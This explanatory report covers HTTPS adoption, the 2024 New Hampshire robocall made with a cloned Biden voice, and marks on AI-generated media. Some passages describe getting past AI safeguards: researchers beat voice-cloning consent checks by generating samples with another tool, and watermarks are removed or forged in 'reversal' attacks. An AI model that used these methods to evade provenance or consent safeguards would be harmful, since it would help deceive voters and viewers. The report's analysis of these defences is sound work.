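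Felt and colleagues attribute HTTPS adoption by the largest sites to public demand and to new browser features that worked only over HTTPS, such as service workers, which let a website keep working offline. In April 2016 Chrome also stopped giving users' locations to sites on plain HTTP. Companies that wanted these features had to adopt HTTPS, but Felt and colleagues did not test how many switched for this reason. Most of the researchers worked for Google or Mozilla, which had imposed the restrictions.

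Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance, which began in June 2013, gave people another reason to want encryption. On one Japanese network link, HTTPS grew from around 20% of web traffic in January 2014 to around 40% three years later. Given the timing, the disclosures may have sped up the move to HTTPS, but some important steps came before them. Google made HTTPS the default for Gmail in 2010, Twitter did the same in 2012, and the two teams behind Let's Encrypt joined forces in May 2013.

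In August 2014 Google began favouring HTTPS sites in its search rankings, calling the advantage "a very lightweight signal". Felt and colleagues write only that it encourages adoption "in theory", and neither they nor Mirian and colleagues measured its effect. Site owners who feared losing visitors might have acted on even a small advantage, but the rise in HTTPS at the time does not show that many did.

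In June 2015 the White House ordered federal agencies to use HTTPS on all their public websites by the end of 2016. The order directly covered only a small part of the web, and its effect outside government is unknown. The 2017 directive that required agencies to enforce DMARC also required HTTPS and HSTS, which suggests that some agencies had not complied with the 2015 order.

The evidence for Chrome's labels is better. In January 2017 Chrome began to show "Not secure" on HTTP pages that asked for passwords or card numbers. It extended the label in October 2017 to HTTP pages where the user typed anything, and in July 2018 to all HTTP pages. Google reported in April 2017 that the share of desktop page visits going to HTTP pages with password or card forms had fallen by 23% since the label first appeared. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, and HTTPS was spreading anyway.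 But the drop came within a few months and on the pages that Chrome had labelled.

The labels cannot have caused the first half of the rise, since most desktop page loads already used HTTPS before the labels appeared. They may have led the remaining large sites to switch. Neowin's *More Chrome traffic is encrypted than ever before* reports that 71 of the top 100 sites used HTTPS by default in 2017, up from 37 a year earlier. Google had announced the first label in September 2016, so site owners had notice, but new browser features and cheaper certificates also influenced them that year.

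The order of these steps mattered. If Chrome had put strong warnings on every HTTP page in 2015, most people would have seen them all day and learned to ignore them, and many small sites would have had to pay for certificates to avoid them. Free certificates made it cheaper to comply, and as more sites adopted HTTPS, Chrome could use stronger warnings on the remaining HTTP sites.

### The last few per cent

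Most of the remaining HTTP traffic comes from private addresses, such as a home router's settings page at 192.168.0.1 or an office's internal site named "intranet". When Thompson and colleagues excluded private sites, the share of page loads over HTTPS on Linux rose from 84% to nearly 97%. Trusted certificates are difficult to get for these sites because millions of networks use the same addresses, so a certificate authority has no single owner to check. The risk is also lower for private sites, because an attacker would have to be on the same local network.

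On the public web, many HTTP connections are invisible to the user. An old address may only redirect the browser to an HTTPS page, so the "Not secure" label never appears. Thompson and colleagues found that many companies could have fixed such addresses fairly easily but had given them no attention. Other sites stayed on HTTP to configure devices in people's homes, because browsers blocked HTTPS pages from sending ordinary HTTP requests to those devices. Chrome has since added a permission that allows these requests. Google also mentions old devices that can't support modern encryption, and countries and organisations that block HTTPS or degrade its performance.

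A small HTTP share can still expose people often. Suppose that 2% of a person's page visits use HTTP, spread evenly, and that the person opens 50 pages a day. The chance of at least one unprotected visit on a given day is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Real visits are not spread evenly. When Google tested a warning before every new HTTP site on a small share of users, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% saw fewer than three. People made more unprotected visits than this, because Chrome did not repeat the warning for sites they visited regularly. But the test showed that Chrome could warn everyone without interrupting most people often.

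In October 2025 Google announced that Chrome would ask users before opening public HTTP sites. It planned to start in April 2026 with more than a billion users who had chosen stronger protection, then turn the warning on for everyone in October. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) confirmed on 21 October 2026 that all users now had the warning by default. It explains that people often overlook the "Not secure" label, which appears only after the browser has connected, when an attacker may already have seen or changed the data.

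According to Pogorelec's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026), Chrome's new warning asks for permission on a user's first visit to an HTTP site, and does not appear again unless the user stays away for at least two weeks. It does not cover private addresses, such as those of routers. Early data showed that nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week. Google says Chrome is the first browser to show such a warning by default. Users can still proceed to the site or turn the warning off in the settings, according to Oberoi's *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* (2026).

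The American phone network could not copy this approach today, because so many calls arrive unsigned that people would soon stop noticing the warning.

### Who decides which certificates count

Browser makers also control which certificate authorities their browsers trust, and an authority without that trust has almost nothing to sell to public websites. In 2011 browser makers removed DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, after a hacker used its systems to issue a false certificate for Google's domains. Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates in 2018 and new ones from Entrust in 2024, after both companies had repeatedly failed to follow the rules.

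Browser makers use the same power to retire old cryptography. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, gives websites just over three months, until 15 March 2027, to replace certificates that depend on an authority's ECDSA P-256 key. Google plans for Chrome to show a full-page warning after that date to visitors of any site still using one.

This control matters because, as Aas and colleagues point out, the system is only as secure as its weakest authority. Even a careful authority can issue a false certificate if an attacker redirects the internet traffic it uses to verify who controls a domain. Public logs of certificates help domain owners discover false ones, but someone has to check the logs, and by then an attacker may have used the certificate.

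### Phishing sites with valid certificates

A phishing site imitates a trusted site to steal passwords or card numbers. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition, published figures from the security company PhishLabs on how many of these sites used HTTPS.

| Third quarter | Phishing sites with HTTPS |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Under 3% |
| 2017 | About 25% |
| 2018 | 49% |
| 2019 | 68% |
| 2020 | 80% |

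The share then levelled off, at 82% in the second quarter of 2021. Phishers had good reason to adopt HTTPS, because from 2017 a fake login page on plain HTTP carried Chrome's "Not secure" label, and a certificate that removed the label was free. Some phishers did not have to request a certificate, because they broke into websites that already had HTTPS or used hosting companies that provided it automatically. The figures do not show how much each of these causes contributed.

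The rise is in the share of phishing sites that used HTTPS. That share would have grown even if the total number of phishing sites had stayed the same, so the rise does not show that HTTPS created more phishing. It is also weak evidence that criminals switched from eavesdropping to phishing, since the two crimes need different skills and phishing was common long before most sites had HTTPS.

The clearer harm was to people who mistook the padlock beside the address for proof that a site was safe. Chrome added to the confusion by showing the word "Secure" next to the padlock until September 2018. In June 2019 the FBI warned people not to trust a site just because it had a padlock. In a 2021 Google study, only 11% of participants correctly understood what the icon meant.

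A rough calculation shows that the padlock was weak evidence of a site's legitimacy. Suppose that 80% of phishing sites and 95% of legitimate page loads used HTTPS, as in about 2020. Seeing HTTPS would multiply the odds of phishing by 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84, a small reduction, while its absence would multiply them by 0.20 ÷ 0.05, or 4. These results are approximate because one percentage counts sites and the other counts page loads, but they support the browsers' decision to warn about HTTP and stop advertising HTTPS.

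In September 2023, Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral sliders icon. Google hoped people would stop reading the icon as a judgement about the site and notice that they could click it to change the site's settings. Chrome removed the padlock on iPhones, where it had no function. HTTP pages kept their "Not secure" label.

Browsers had also tried to show who was behind a website, which was the web's closest equivalent to an attestation level. Some authorities sold more expensive "extended validation" certificates after checking a company's legal identity, and browsers displayed the company's name beside the address. Aas and colleagues cite research in which users neither noticed nor understood the difference, and the main browsers removed the display.

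People still disagree about whether certificate authorities should refuse certificates to phishing sites. Let's Encrypt used to check applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites, but stopped. Aas and colleagues argue that authorities don't see a site's content, which can change faster than they can issue or revoke a certificate. An authority can also only block a whole domain, so one malicious advert could take down a major news site, whereas a browser can block a single page.

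This argument is strong for honest sites that have been hacked, but weaker for a newly registered domain that contains a bank's name, because the certificate authority sees the name before it issues one. Still, some of these domains are legitimate, and a phisher refused by one authority can apply to another.

### What became harder

HTTPS should be judged by whether outsiders can still read and alter web traffic. Phishing figures are a poor test because HTTPS was never meant to stop phishing. No good count exists of the attacks HTTPS has prevented, but older attacks show how easily many people could once read or alter traffic. In 2010, a free browser add-on named Firesheep let anyone on an open Wi-Fi network take over strangers' Facebook and Twitter accounts. In 2014, privacy researchers found that Verizon was adding a tracking code to its mobile customers' HTTP requests. In 2015, a system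 in China altered unencrypted traffic so that visitors' browsers would flood the software site GitHub with requests.

None of these methods works on a properly protected HTTPS connection. The attacker would need a false certificate, control of the user's device or access to the website's own systems. Governments can still order a company to hand over its users' data, and internet providers can often see which sites a customer visits. But an eavesdropper who once collected whole pages from a single cable now gets mostly encrypted data, and must target each company or user separately to read it.

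Partial HTTPS coverage protects people against mass surveillance roughly in proportion to the traffic it covers. It is much less reliable against a capable attacker who targets one person, because the attacker can wait for a single unprotected visit. In 2023 the research group Citizen Lab reported such an attack on Ahmed Eltantawy, an Egyptian politician who planned to run for president. When he visited certain HTTP sites on his phone, equipment on the network redirected him to a site that tried to install spyware. A browser that asked before connecting over HTTP would have given him a chance to refuse.

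## The 2024 New Hampshire robocall with a cloned voice

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters answered calls that used an imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. At least 3,978 of the calls carried an A-level attestation for a number the caller had no right to use. Investigators identified the organiser within about three weeks, after the primary had taken place.

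### How Kramer arranged the calls

According to Connecticut Public (2025), the organiser was Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for the campaign of Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals. Kramer said the campaign knew nothing about the calls. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) uses emails, text messages and an interview to reconstruct what he did.

On Friday 19 January, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, which plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, to send a robocall on Sunday night. At 8:57 the next morning he emailed a script to a New Orleans magician he knew, who made the audio with software on the website of ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. Kramer had two versions by 10:13, and his father paid the magician $150. The script told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November.

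Kramer also wanted a number that people would answer. In federal election filings he found the mobile number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was treasurer of a group urging voters to write Biden's name on the ballot. The message told people to call that number to stop getting calls. The former chair began receiving calls at about 6:17 on Sunday evening and reported them to the state attorney general the next morning.

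Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls and finished at 7:12 p.m., about an hour after the start time Kramer had set. It used the equipment of Life Corporation, a company under common ownership, which passed calls to Lingo Telecom. Lingo recorded putting 3,978 calls, 42% of the total, onto the public network. Shortly before the FCC proposed a fine, Lingo reported 13,235 A-level calls from Life that displayed the number. That is more than the total Life had given, and the FCC had no time to check it, so the true share of calls with an A is uncertain.

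Kramer told the magician that nobody could trace the calls because the number was false, but a traceback does not depend on the displayed number. The Industry Traceback Group identified Lingo, and Lingo named Life. In its answer to a subpoena, dated 7 February, Life named Voice Broadcasting and its client, Kramer. The magician went public on 23 February, and Kramer accepted responsibility three days later.

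### Why the calls received an A

The calls did not qualify for an A because Lingo's customer, Life, had no link to the former chair's number. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) explains that Lingo relied on a one-page form from July 2021, on which Life had ticked a box to certify that it would identify its own customers and had verified their links to any numbers they used. Lingo then gave an A to all of Life's calls, including those that displayed numbers from other phone companies.

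According to the settlement in the FCC's *Order* (2024), Lingo had researched Life and had 16 years of experience with its traffic, but took no further step to find out whether Life's customers could use the number on these calls. Lingo's explanation also changed. In February 2024 it told the FCC that a switch had "inadvertently" signed the calls with an A, and in March it said it had verified the number through its contract with Life.

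Lingo's second explanation had some basis in the ATIS standard, which mentions a business agreement as one way to establish a customer's right to a number. The FCC replied that a blanket form that shifts the whole duty to the customer is not enough. Brendan Carr, then a commissioner and now the agency's chairman, voted for the notice but warned against creating new duties through enforcement. The parties settled before any court ruled on the dispute.

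The FCC had proposed a fine of $2 million, or $1,000 for each of 2,000 calls it had verified. On 21 August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million, payable in four instalments over a year. Lingo admitted the facts about its checks but did not admit in the agreement that it broke the rules.

Under the compliance terms, Lingo may give an A only when it supplied the caller's number. This is stricter than the industry standard, and it means an honest customer who brings a number from another company can't get an A from Lingo. Lingo must also collect identity documents for customers who buy the kind of connection Life used, and confirm that no court or agency has ruled against them over robocalls. It may not accept cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency. The terms last until August 2027, and the FCC can add a year for each breach.

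These terms apply to only one company, but in April 2026 the FCC asked for comments on rules that would require every originating provider to identify its customers and verify the information those customers provide, according to the FCC's May 2026 proposals on attestation.

### What the voice tool required

The FCC based its identification of ElevenLabs on an analysis of the recording by Pindrop, a voice security company, and on the magician's account to NBC News. Wired reported in January 2024 that ElevenLabs' safety policy advised users to get a person's permission before cloning their voice. But the policy allowed cloning without permission for some non-commercial purposes, including political speech that contributed to public debate. On 26 January, five days after the calls went out, Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs had suspended the account behind the recording.

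ElevenLabs later made this misuse harder with a block that protects only the people on a list. In May 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested six voice-cloning tools and found that ElevenLabs blocked attempts to clone the voices of American and British politicians.

A consent check could protect everyone else, but many companies used a weak one. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, examined six voice-cloning companies in March 2025. Four of them, including ElevenLabs, only asked users to tick a box saying they had the right to clone the voice. The box has the same weakness as the form Life gave Lingo, because in both cases the company accepts the word of the person it is meant to check. Descript, one of the other two, required a recorded statement of consent, which is harder to fake.

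### The rulings, the fine and the verdict

On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which generally forbids calls to homes with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient has agreed. The ruling changed little for a case like Kramer's, because his message was a recording and the law would have covered it even if a human impressionist had read the script. It matters more for AI systems that hold live conversations.

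The FCC did not use that law against Kramer or Lingo, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024). The agency fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which prohibits false caller ID intended to defraud or cause harm. The $6 million fine, adopted on 26 September 2024, was $2,000 for each of 3,000 calls the agency had verified. The FCC did not need to show that the calls had kept anyone from voting.

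In May 2024 the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) announced 13 felony charges of voter suppression against Kramer and 13 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate. He stood trial on 11 of each, and a jury acquitted him on all 22 on 13 June 2025. He admitted arranging the calls but testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI. He also argued that the voter suppression law did not apply, because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned the primary and it was only a straw poll. The verdict does not show which argument, if any, persuaded the jurors.

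The League of Women Voters and three voters won their civil case, largely because Kramer never responded to it. The claims against Lingo ended in March 2025, and Life and Voice Broadcasting agreed to a court judgment in May. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains that the acquittal did not prevent the civil claims, which arose under different laws and needed less proof. Judge McAuliffe's *Order* (2025) approved the recommendations on 20 November 2025. The court awarded each voter $7,500 and banned Kramer from running similar schemes. All three voters had recognised the call as a fake and had voted.

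Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December that Kramer had refused to pay either the voters or the FCC. Lingo agreed to pay and to change how it signs calls. A regulator has more influence over a phone company that wants to stay in business than over an individual who ignores it.

### What would have stopped the calls

No single change in the table would have stopped the calls with certainty. A consent check that the magician could not get around comes closest, but it would have worked only if Kramer had then given up.

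| Change | Effect on the calls | Effect on tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attestation by Lingo | Little or none | None |
| Blocking by the receiving companies | Might have stopped some of the later calls | None |
| Strong consent check in the voice tool | Would have stopped this recording, but not a switch to another tool | None |
| Watermark in the audio | None | Could have confirmed the tool sooner |
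| Downloadable voice model instead of ElevenLabs | None | Would have removed one source of evidence |

Lingo knew Life but had not verified the number, so the correct attestation level was a B. The FCC argued that the false A made other companies less likely to block or flag the calls. That is plausible, but a B is a weak warning, because so few B-level calls are robocalls. A correct level from Lingo also would not have changed the calls that other companies carried.

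The FCC also made the stronger claim that proper customer checks would probably have exposed the hoax. General research on Life Corporation would not have exposed it, because Life was an established customer with a long record. Lingo would have had to ask for evidence about this particular number and refuse the calls when it received none. Kramer could then have rented a New Hampshire number and correctly received an A-level attestation. The former chair's name would not have appeared on voters' screens, but they would still have heard the same voice.

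The receiving phone companies could not have blocked the calls based on the recording, because a company decides whether to connect a call before anyone answers. A rule against unsigned calls would not have stopped the 3,978 calls that Lingo signed. The best clue was the burst of thousands of calls from one mobile number in about an hour. Software that watches for such patterns might have caught the burst partway through, though each receiving company saw only its own share of the calls. Blocking the number would also have blocked real calls from the former chair, who was trying to correct the message that evening.

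On 6 February, 16 days after voters received the calls, the FCC told phone companies that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not deal with illegal calls within 48 hours. The threat came far too late to stop this campaign, though it could discourage a second one.

A consent check that only required ticking a box would not have prevented the robocall, because someone willing to imitate the president for money would also tick the box. Requiring the speaker to read a new sentence aloud would have been a real obstacle, but some of the tools that the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested asked for a unique voice sample, and its researchers got past this by generating one with a different cloning tool. Kramer needed only one short recording and had a day and a half to get it, so a strict check at one company would have delayed him without necessarily stopping him. Consent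 checks would be more effective if every capable tool had them.

A watermark hidden in the audio could not have stopped the calls, because no company along the route was checking for one. If it had survived the phone line, investigators could have used it to confirm which tool had produced the voice. But it would have added little, because Pindrop reached the same conclusion by analysing the sound, and investigators found Kramer through phone records. A watermark would have been more useful if the magician who made the recording had stayed silent and ElevenLabs could have linked the mark to his account.

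If the magician had run an open-weight model on his own computer, he would have faced no consent check, and no company could have suspended his account. He could also have removed or switched off any watermark. Voters would have received the same calls with the same attestation. Investigators would still have traced the calls to Kramer, because each step from Lingo to Voice Broadcasting relied on call records, not on the origin of the voice.

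## Marks on AI-generated media: who adds them, who removes them and who checks

Google, Meta, OpenAI and many smaller companies now mark the images their AI tools generate, and European and Californian law has required such marks since August 2026. Social platforms are less reliable at labelling AI-generated media. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a March 2026 test in which a reporter posted AI-generated images and videos to five platforms that had promised to label them. The two best platforms labelled 67% of the posts, and Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. A picture without a label may therefore come from a camera, from an AI tool that adds no mark, or from a tool whose mark the platform ignored.

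### A signed record and a hidden pattern

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft helped to found. The signed record is called a Content Credential, or manifest, and has three parts (C2PA, 2025). Assertions are statements about the file, such as that an AI tool created it. A claim connects the assertions to the company making them, and a digital signature protects the whole record.

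One of the assertions must tie the manifest to the file. The generator's software runs the image data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number that changes if anyone alters the data. The software stores this number in the manifest, and a checker later repeats the calculation. The numbers differ if someone has edited the image since it was signed or copied the manifest onto another image.

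The signature relies on the same type of certificate that websites use, but C2PA keeps its own list of trusted certificate authorities. A forger can sign a manifest with a home-made certificate and produce a mathematically valid signature, but a checker that uses the list will not recognise the signer. Certificates from C2PA's conformance programme also record how secure the signing product is. This is the nearest equivalent to an attestation level, although it grades the product and not the company's knowledge of its user. A valid manifest shows that the record is intact and the signer is trusted, but C2PA does not judge whether the contents are true.

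A watermark puts information into the picture itself. An encoder adds a secret pattern too faint to see, and a detector looks for it. In a simplified version, the encoder makes each of 10,000 small patches slightly lighter or darker according to a secret key. In an unmarked picture, about 5,000 patches would match the key by chance, rarely over 150 more or fewer. If 5,500 patches still match after someone has compressed the picture, chance is not a believable explanation. SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, uses neural networks to write and read a more complicated pattern, but its detector also depends on statistical evidence and can miss a damaged mark.

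Signed metadata can hold a more detailed history than a watermark, but it is easier to lose. *Content Credentials* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with Australian, British and Canadian agencies, describes "durable" credentials that combine the two. The watermark carries an identifier, so if the picture loses its metadata, a detector can read the identifier and retrieve a copy of the manifest from a database. Durable credentials also use a fingerprint, a short summary of how the picture looks, which stays the same after small edits. A checker can compare it with a database of known fingerprints.

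In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) examined many combinations of these methods and the attacks on them. They concluded that a check deserves high confidence when it finds a valid manifest attached to the file or a watermark that leads back to one. They advised against relying on fingerprints for public checks, because different pictures can share a fingerprint and a person may need to review the matches.

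### One image, from generator to viewer

If someone asks ChatGPT for a photograph of a flooded railway station, OpenAI embeds a SynthID watermark in the image and attaches a signed manifest. The watermark changes the image data, so it has to go in before the software computes the manifest's hash.

The person then posts the image to a social platform, which makes smaller, compressed copies for phones. These copies don't match the hash in the original manifest, so the manifest would fail verification if the platform left it attached. A careful platform would read the manifest at upload, label the post, and sign a new manifest that lists the original image as an "ingredient". A less careful platform discards the metadata, much as an old phone link drops a call's signature.

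If the platform adds no label, a viewer has to become suspicious, save the picture, guess which company's checking tool to try and upload it there. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public tool that, at its launch in May, covered only OpenAI's own images. The tool confirms that an image came from OpenAI if it finds a mark, but the result is inconclusive if it finds none, because someone may have removed the marks.

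Another viewer takes a screenshot of the post and shares it on a second platform. The screenshot has no manifest, so the second platform can identify the image only by looking for the watermark.

### Which tools and cameras add marks

OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to images in 2024 and added the SynthID watermark in May 2026. It extended the watermark to audio in July and began marking text in the European Union in October. Google also attaches C2PA manifests to its images. Meta AI instead writes "made with AI" into an ordinary metadata field, without a signature, according to *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC). The IPTC sets technical standards for news media and defined the field that Meta uses.

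Providers can promise to add marks by signing a voluntary EU code of practice. On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the code's section for providers, up from 82 in August. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes open-weight image models. Adobe, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, Suno and xAI were not on the list, but they may still mark their output, and the law applies to them whether or not they sign. The number of signatories is a poor measure of coverage because it gives Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council the same weight as OpenAI.

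Some cameras and phones can sign genuine photographs. Young and colleagues name Google's Pixel 10 and recent models from Canon, Leica and Nikon. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, World Privacy Forum's technical review of the standard, also lists early uses in phone chips, search, advertising, news publishing and office documents. These lists do not show how many people use the feature.

Signing inside a camera is harder to secure than signing on a company's servers, because the camera's owner can physically tamper with it. Young and colleagues say that an ordinary offline camera cannot give high-confidence results without a secure enclave, a protected part of the chip that keeps the signing key away from the rest of the device. They still expect attention to move from marking AI images toward certifying real ones. Certifying real images has the advantage that honest photographers want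 to keep the mark, whereas forgers want to remove marks from AI images.

Signed images remain rare on news sites. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) describes an automated survey of 6,845 images, mostly from news sites, up to 1 July. Only 15, or 0.22%, had a manifest, and four of those were on IPTC's own site. Thirteen of the manifests were valid. One had an expired certificate, and the other was invalid because the image was changed after signing, probably when it was recompressed for delivery. The survey looked only for C2PA manifests, so it would have missed watermarks. It also cannot show how many images had a manifest before the publisher's software processed them.

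### What platforms did with marked files

Three tests followed AI-generated files onto social platforms.

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, 2025 | An AI video on eight platforms | One platform disclosed that it was AI; all eight removed the digital marker |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 correctly labelled (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about 33%, Instagram 14% |

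In a Washington Post test recorded in the AI Incident Database, YouTube told viewers that a clip was synthetic, in a description they had to open, but removed the signed metadata from the video. Anyone who downloaded the clip and posted it elsewhere would have passed on a file without that metadata. A platform can therefore do well in Indicator's audits, which counted labels, and still remove the metadata that other platforms could have used to identify the clip as synthetic.

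In the October audit, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools. TikTok labelled only videos from its own tool. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA, said many platforms read the manifests but sometimes use them only internally. By March every platform except Instagram had improved, partly because Google was attaching its manifests more consistently.

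Many of the remaining failures came from mismatched formats. IPTC found that LinkedIn read C2PA manifests but not the ordinary metadata field that Meta AI uses, while Instagram seemed to read that field but not the manifests. Pinterest read the field and OpenAI's manifests, but could not interpret Google's more complex ones. LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised two of the three companies' marks. If the reporter posted about the same number of files from each company, this alone would explain why both platforms scored 67%.

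The labelling problem looks easier to solve than the one on the phone network, because no platform has to replace old equipment or wait for every other platform. LinkedIn has shown that software can read the Google manifests that Pinterest missed. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, blames a lack of will. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, says there may be real technical obstacles but wants companies to say exactly what they are. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok told Indicator in October that labelling was still in progress. Platforms have had less reason to finish the work than Google had to reject unauthenticated email, because a missing AI label rarely drives away a user or an advertiser.

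These audits tested labelling under favourable conditions. The reporter used tools from three large companies and did not try to hide where the files came from, although the device used for uploading affected the results. Someone who wanted to deceive viewers could choose another tool or remove the marks first, so the share of deceptive images that gets labelled is probably lower than these figures.

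### How viewers can check

Several companies, including Meta and TikTok, introduced tools for detecting AI content in the summer of 2026, according to the EBU (2026), an association of public broadcasters. Coverage is incomplete here too. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights organisation, surveyed 13 companies (*AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*). Seven seemed to have no dedicated public tool, although the new laws appeared to require one. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every image from the company's own generator.

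The survey measured whether tools exist and work. There is little public evidence of how many people use them, and they take enough effort that most people scrolling past a picture probably will not.

Some people ask a chatbot instead, which can be worse than not checking. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked three chatbots about AI-generated videos. ChatGPT said in 2.5% of tests that it could not detect such content, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%. More often, they gave confident wrong answers. Even when the videos still carried the visible watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, Grok failed to identify them in 30% of cases and ChatGPT in 7.5%, while Gemini identified them all, The Decoder reports.

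### What the law requires

The European Union, California and China each divide the work differently among generators, platforms and device makers.

| Law | Generators | Platforms | Device makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Machine-readable marks, from 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December for older ones | No duty to keep or show marks | None |
| California AI Transparency Act | Hidden marks and a free checking tool, from 2 August 2026 | Large platforms must detect, keep and show marks from January 2027 | Must give users the option to mark recordings, from January 2028 |
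| China's labelling measures | Visible and hidden labels, from 1 September 2025 | Must check for hidden labels and warn viewers | None |

Article 50 of the AI Act originally had a single starting date. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market four more months to comply. That period ended on 2 December, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Companies that fail to mark their output risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Businesses that use AI systems must also label deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest, but people acting privately are exempt.

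The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies a recognised way to comply with the Act and states that it adds no further duties. IPTC (2026) reports that signatories agree to use both signed metadata and a hidden watermark, to provide a free means of detection, and to avoid removing existing marks from content that users feed into their systems. The code asks for two methods because the Commission has found no single technique that meets the Act's standard, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. By 2 February 2027 signatories must also make their detectors work together, so that a checker doesn't have to try each company's tool in turn.

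California has changed its law twice since passing it in 2024. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, a 2025 bill, delayed the law until August 2026 and added duties for large platforms. A second bill, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 removed a threshold of one million monthly users, so the law now also applies to small generators. State authorities can seek civil penalties, but individuals cannot sue, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

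The platform duty that takes effect in January is the most important of these changes for reducing transit loss. It will require large platforms to keep marks that follow recognised standards, where technically feasible, and to let users inspect them. If platforms comply, Indicator's next audit should find much higher figures, at least for users in California.

China already requires platforms to check for AI-generated content, and its measures set three grades of warning. If a platform finds a hidden label, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If only the uploader says the content is AI-generated, the platform must say that it may be. If the platform finds other traces of AI, it must say that the content is suspected to be AI-generated. An unmarked file can therefore still receive a warning. An earlier Chinese rule, which Young and colleagues describe, forbids people to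 delete, alter or conceal the labels.

### Where open-weight models fit

Article 50 applies to AI systems, not to the models inside them. A company that builds an image app on an open-weight model must mark the app's output, even if the model's developer didn't help. A developer that releases only the model has no duty to mark, though it can sign the EU code voluntarily. The first draft of the code suggested that such developers build marks into the model's parameters during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. This would mark the output of people who run the model unchanged, but someone with the parameters could retrain the model to weaken the mark.

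California's law goes further. From January 2027, sites that offer generative systems for download may not knowingly provide one that does not add hidden marks. A developer that knows an identifiable licensee has altered its system so that it no longer complies has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. But the developer has no duty to look for violations, and the rule has little effect on anonymous users who have already downloaded a model.

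China's measures regulate services and contain no separate rules for open-weight models. In all three places, the law can be enforced against a business that offers an unmarked generator to the public, but much less easily against someone who runs one at home. A forger may not need the most capable model, only one good enough to convince someone looking at a phone.

### Marks that people remove or forge

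California requires hidden marks to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Young and colleagues consider this standard unattainable today. Beginners can remove visible watermarks with widely available tools. Hidden ones take more skill, but researchers have removed them almost perfectly from images and audio with little loss of quality. AI image editing can also destroy watermarks that survive ordinary compression and resizing, even when the user doesn't mean to remove them.

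The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) says that screenshots and file compression can remove watermarks relatively easily. OpenAI, by contrast, chose SynthID partly because watermarks can survive screenshots. The committee was describing all watermarks, visible and hidden, which vary greatly in quality. The best hidden watermarks probably survive casual sharing, but none is safe from an expert who wants to remove it.

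Public detectors make marks easier to remove, because an attacker can use one to check whether a removal attempt has worked. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens its detector to everyone. But journalists and ordinary viewers need access, and both European and Californian rules require it. SB 1000 does allow companies to set reasonable limits on access to prevent misuse.

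Attackers can also manipulate marks to make a genuine photograph appear AI-generated or an AI image appear genuine, which Young and colleagues call "reversal" attacks. The committee warns that people can put a generator's watermark on real images. A politician could then cite the watermark to dismiss a damaging photograph. A signed manifest and a watermark can also contradict each other, if the manifest omits the use of AI but the generator's watermark remains. A platform that checks only the manifest would miss the contradiction.

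One proposed defence is to show viewers more detail. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how manifests can record whether AI created a file or only modified it. Young and colleagues want platforms to also show which part of a picture changed, so that a retouched patch of sky doesn't discredit the rest of the photograph.

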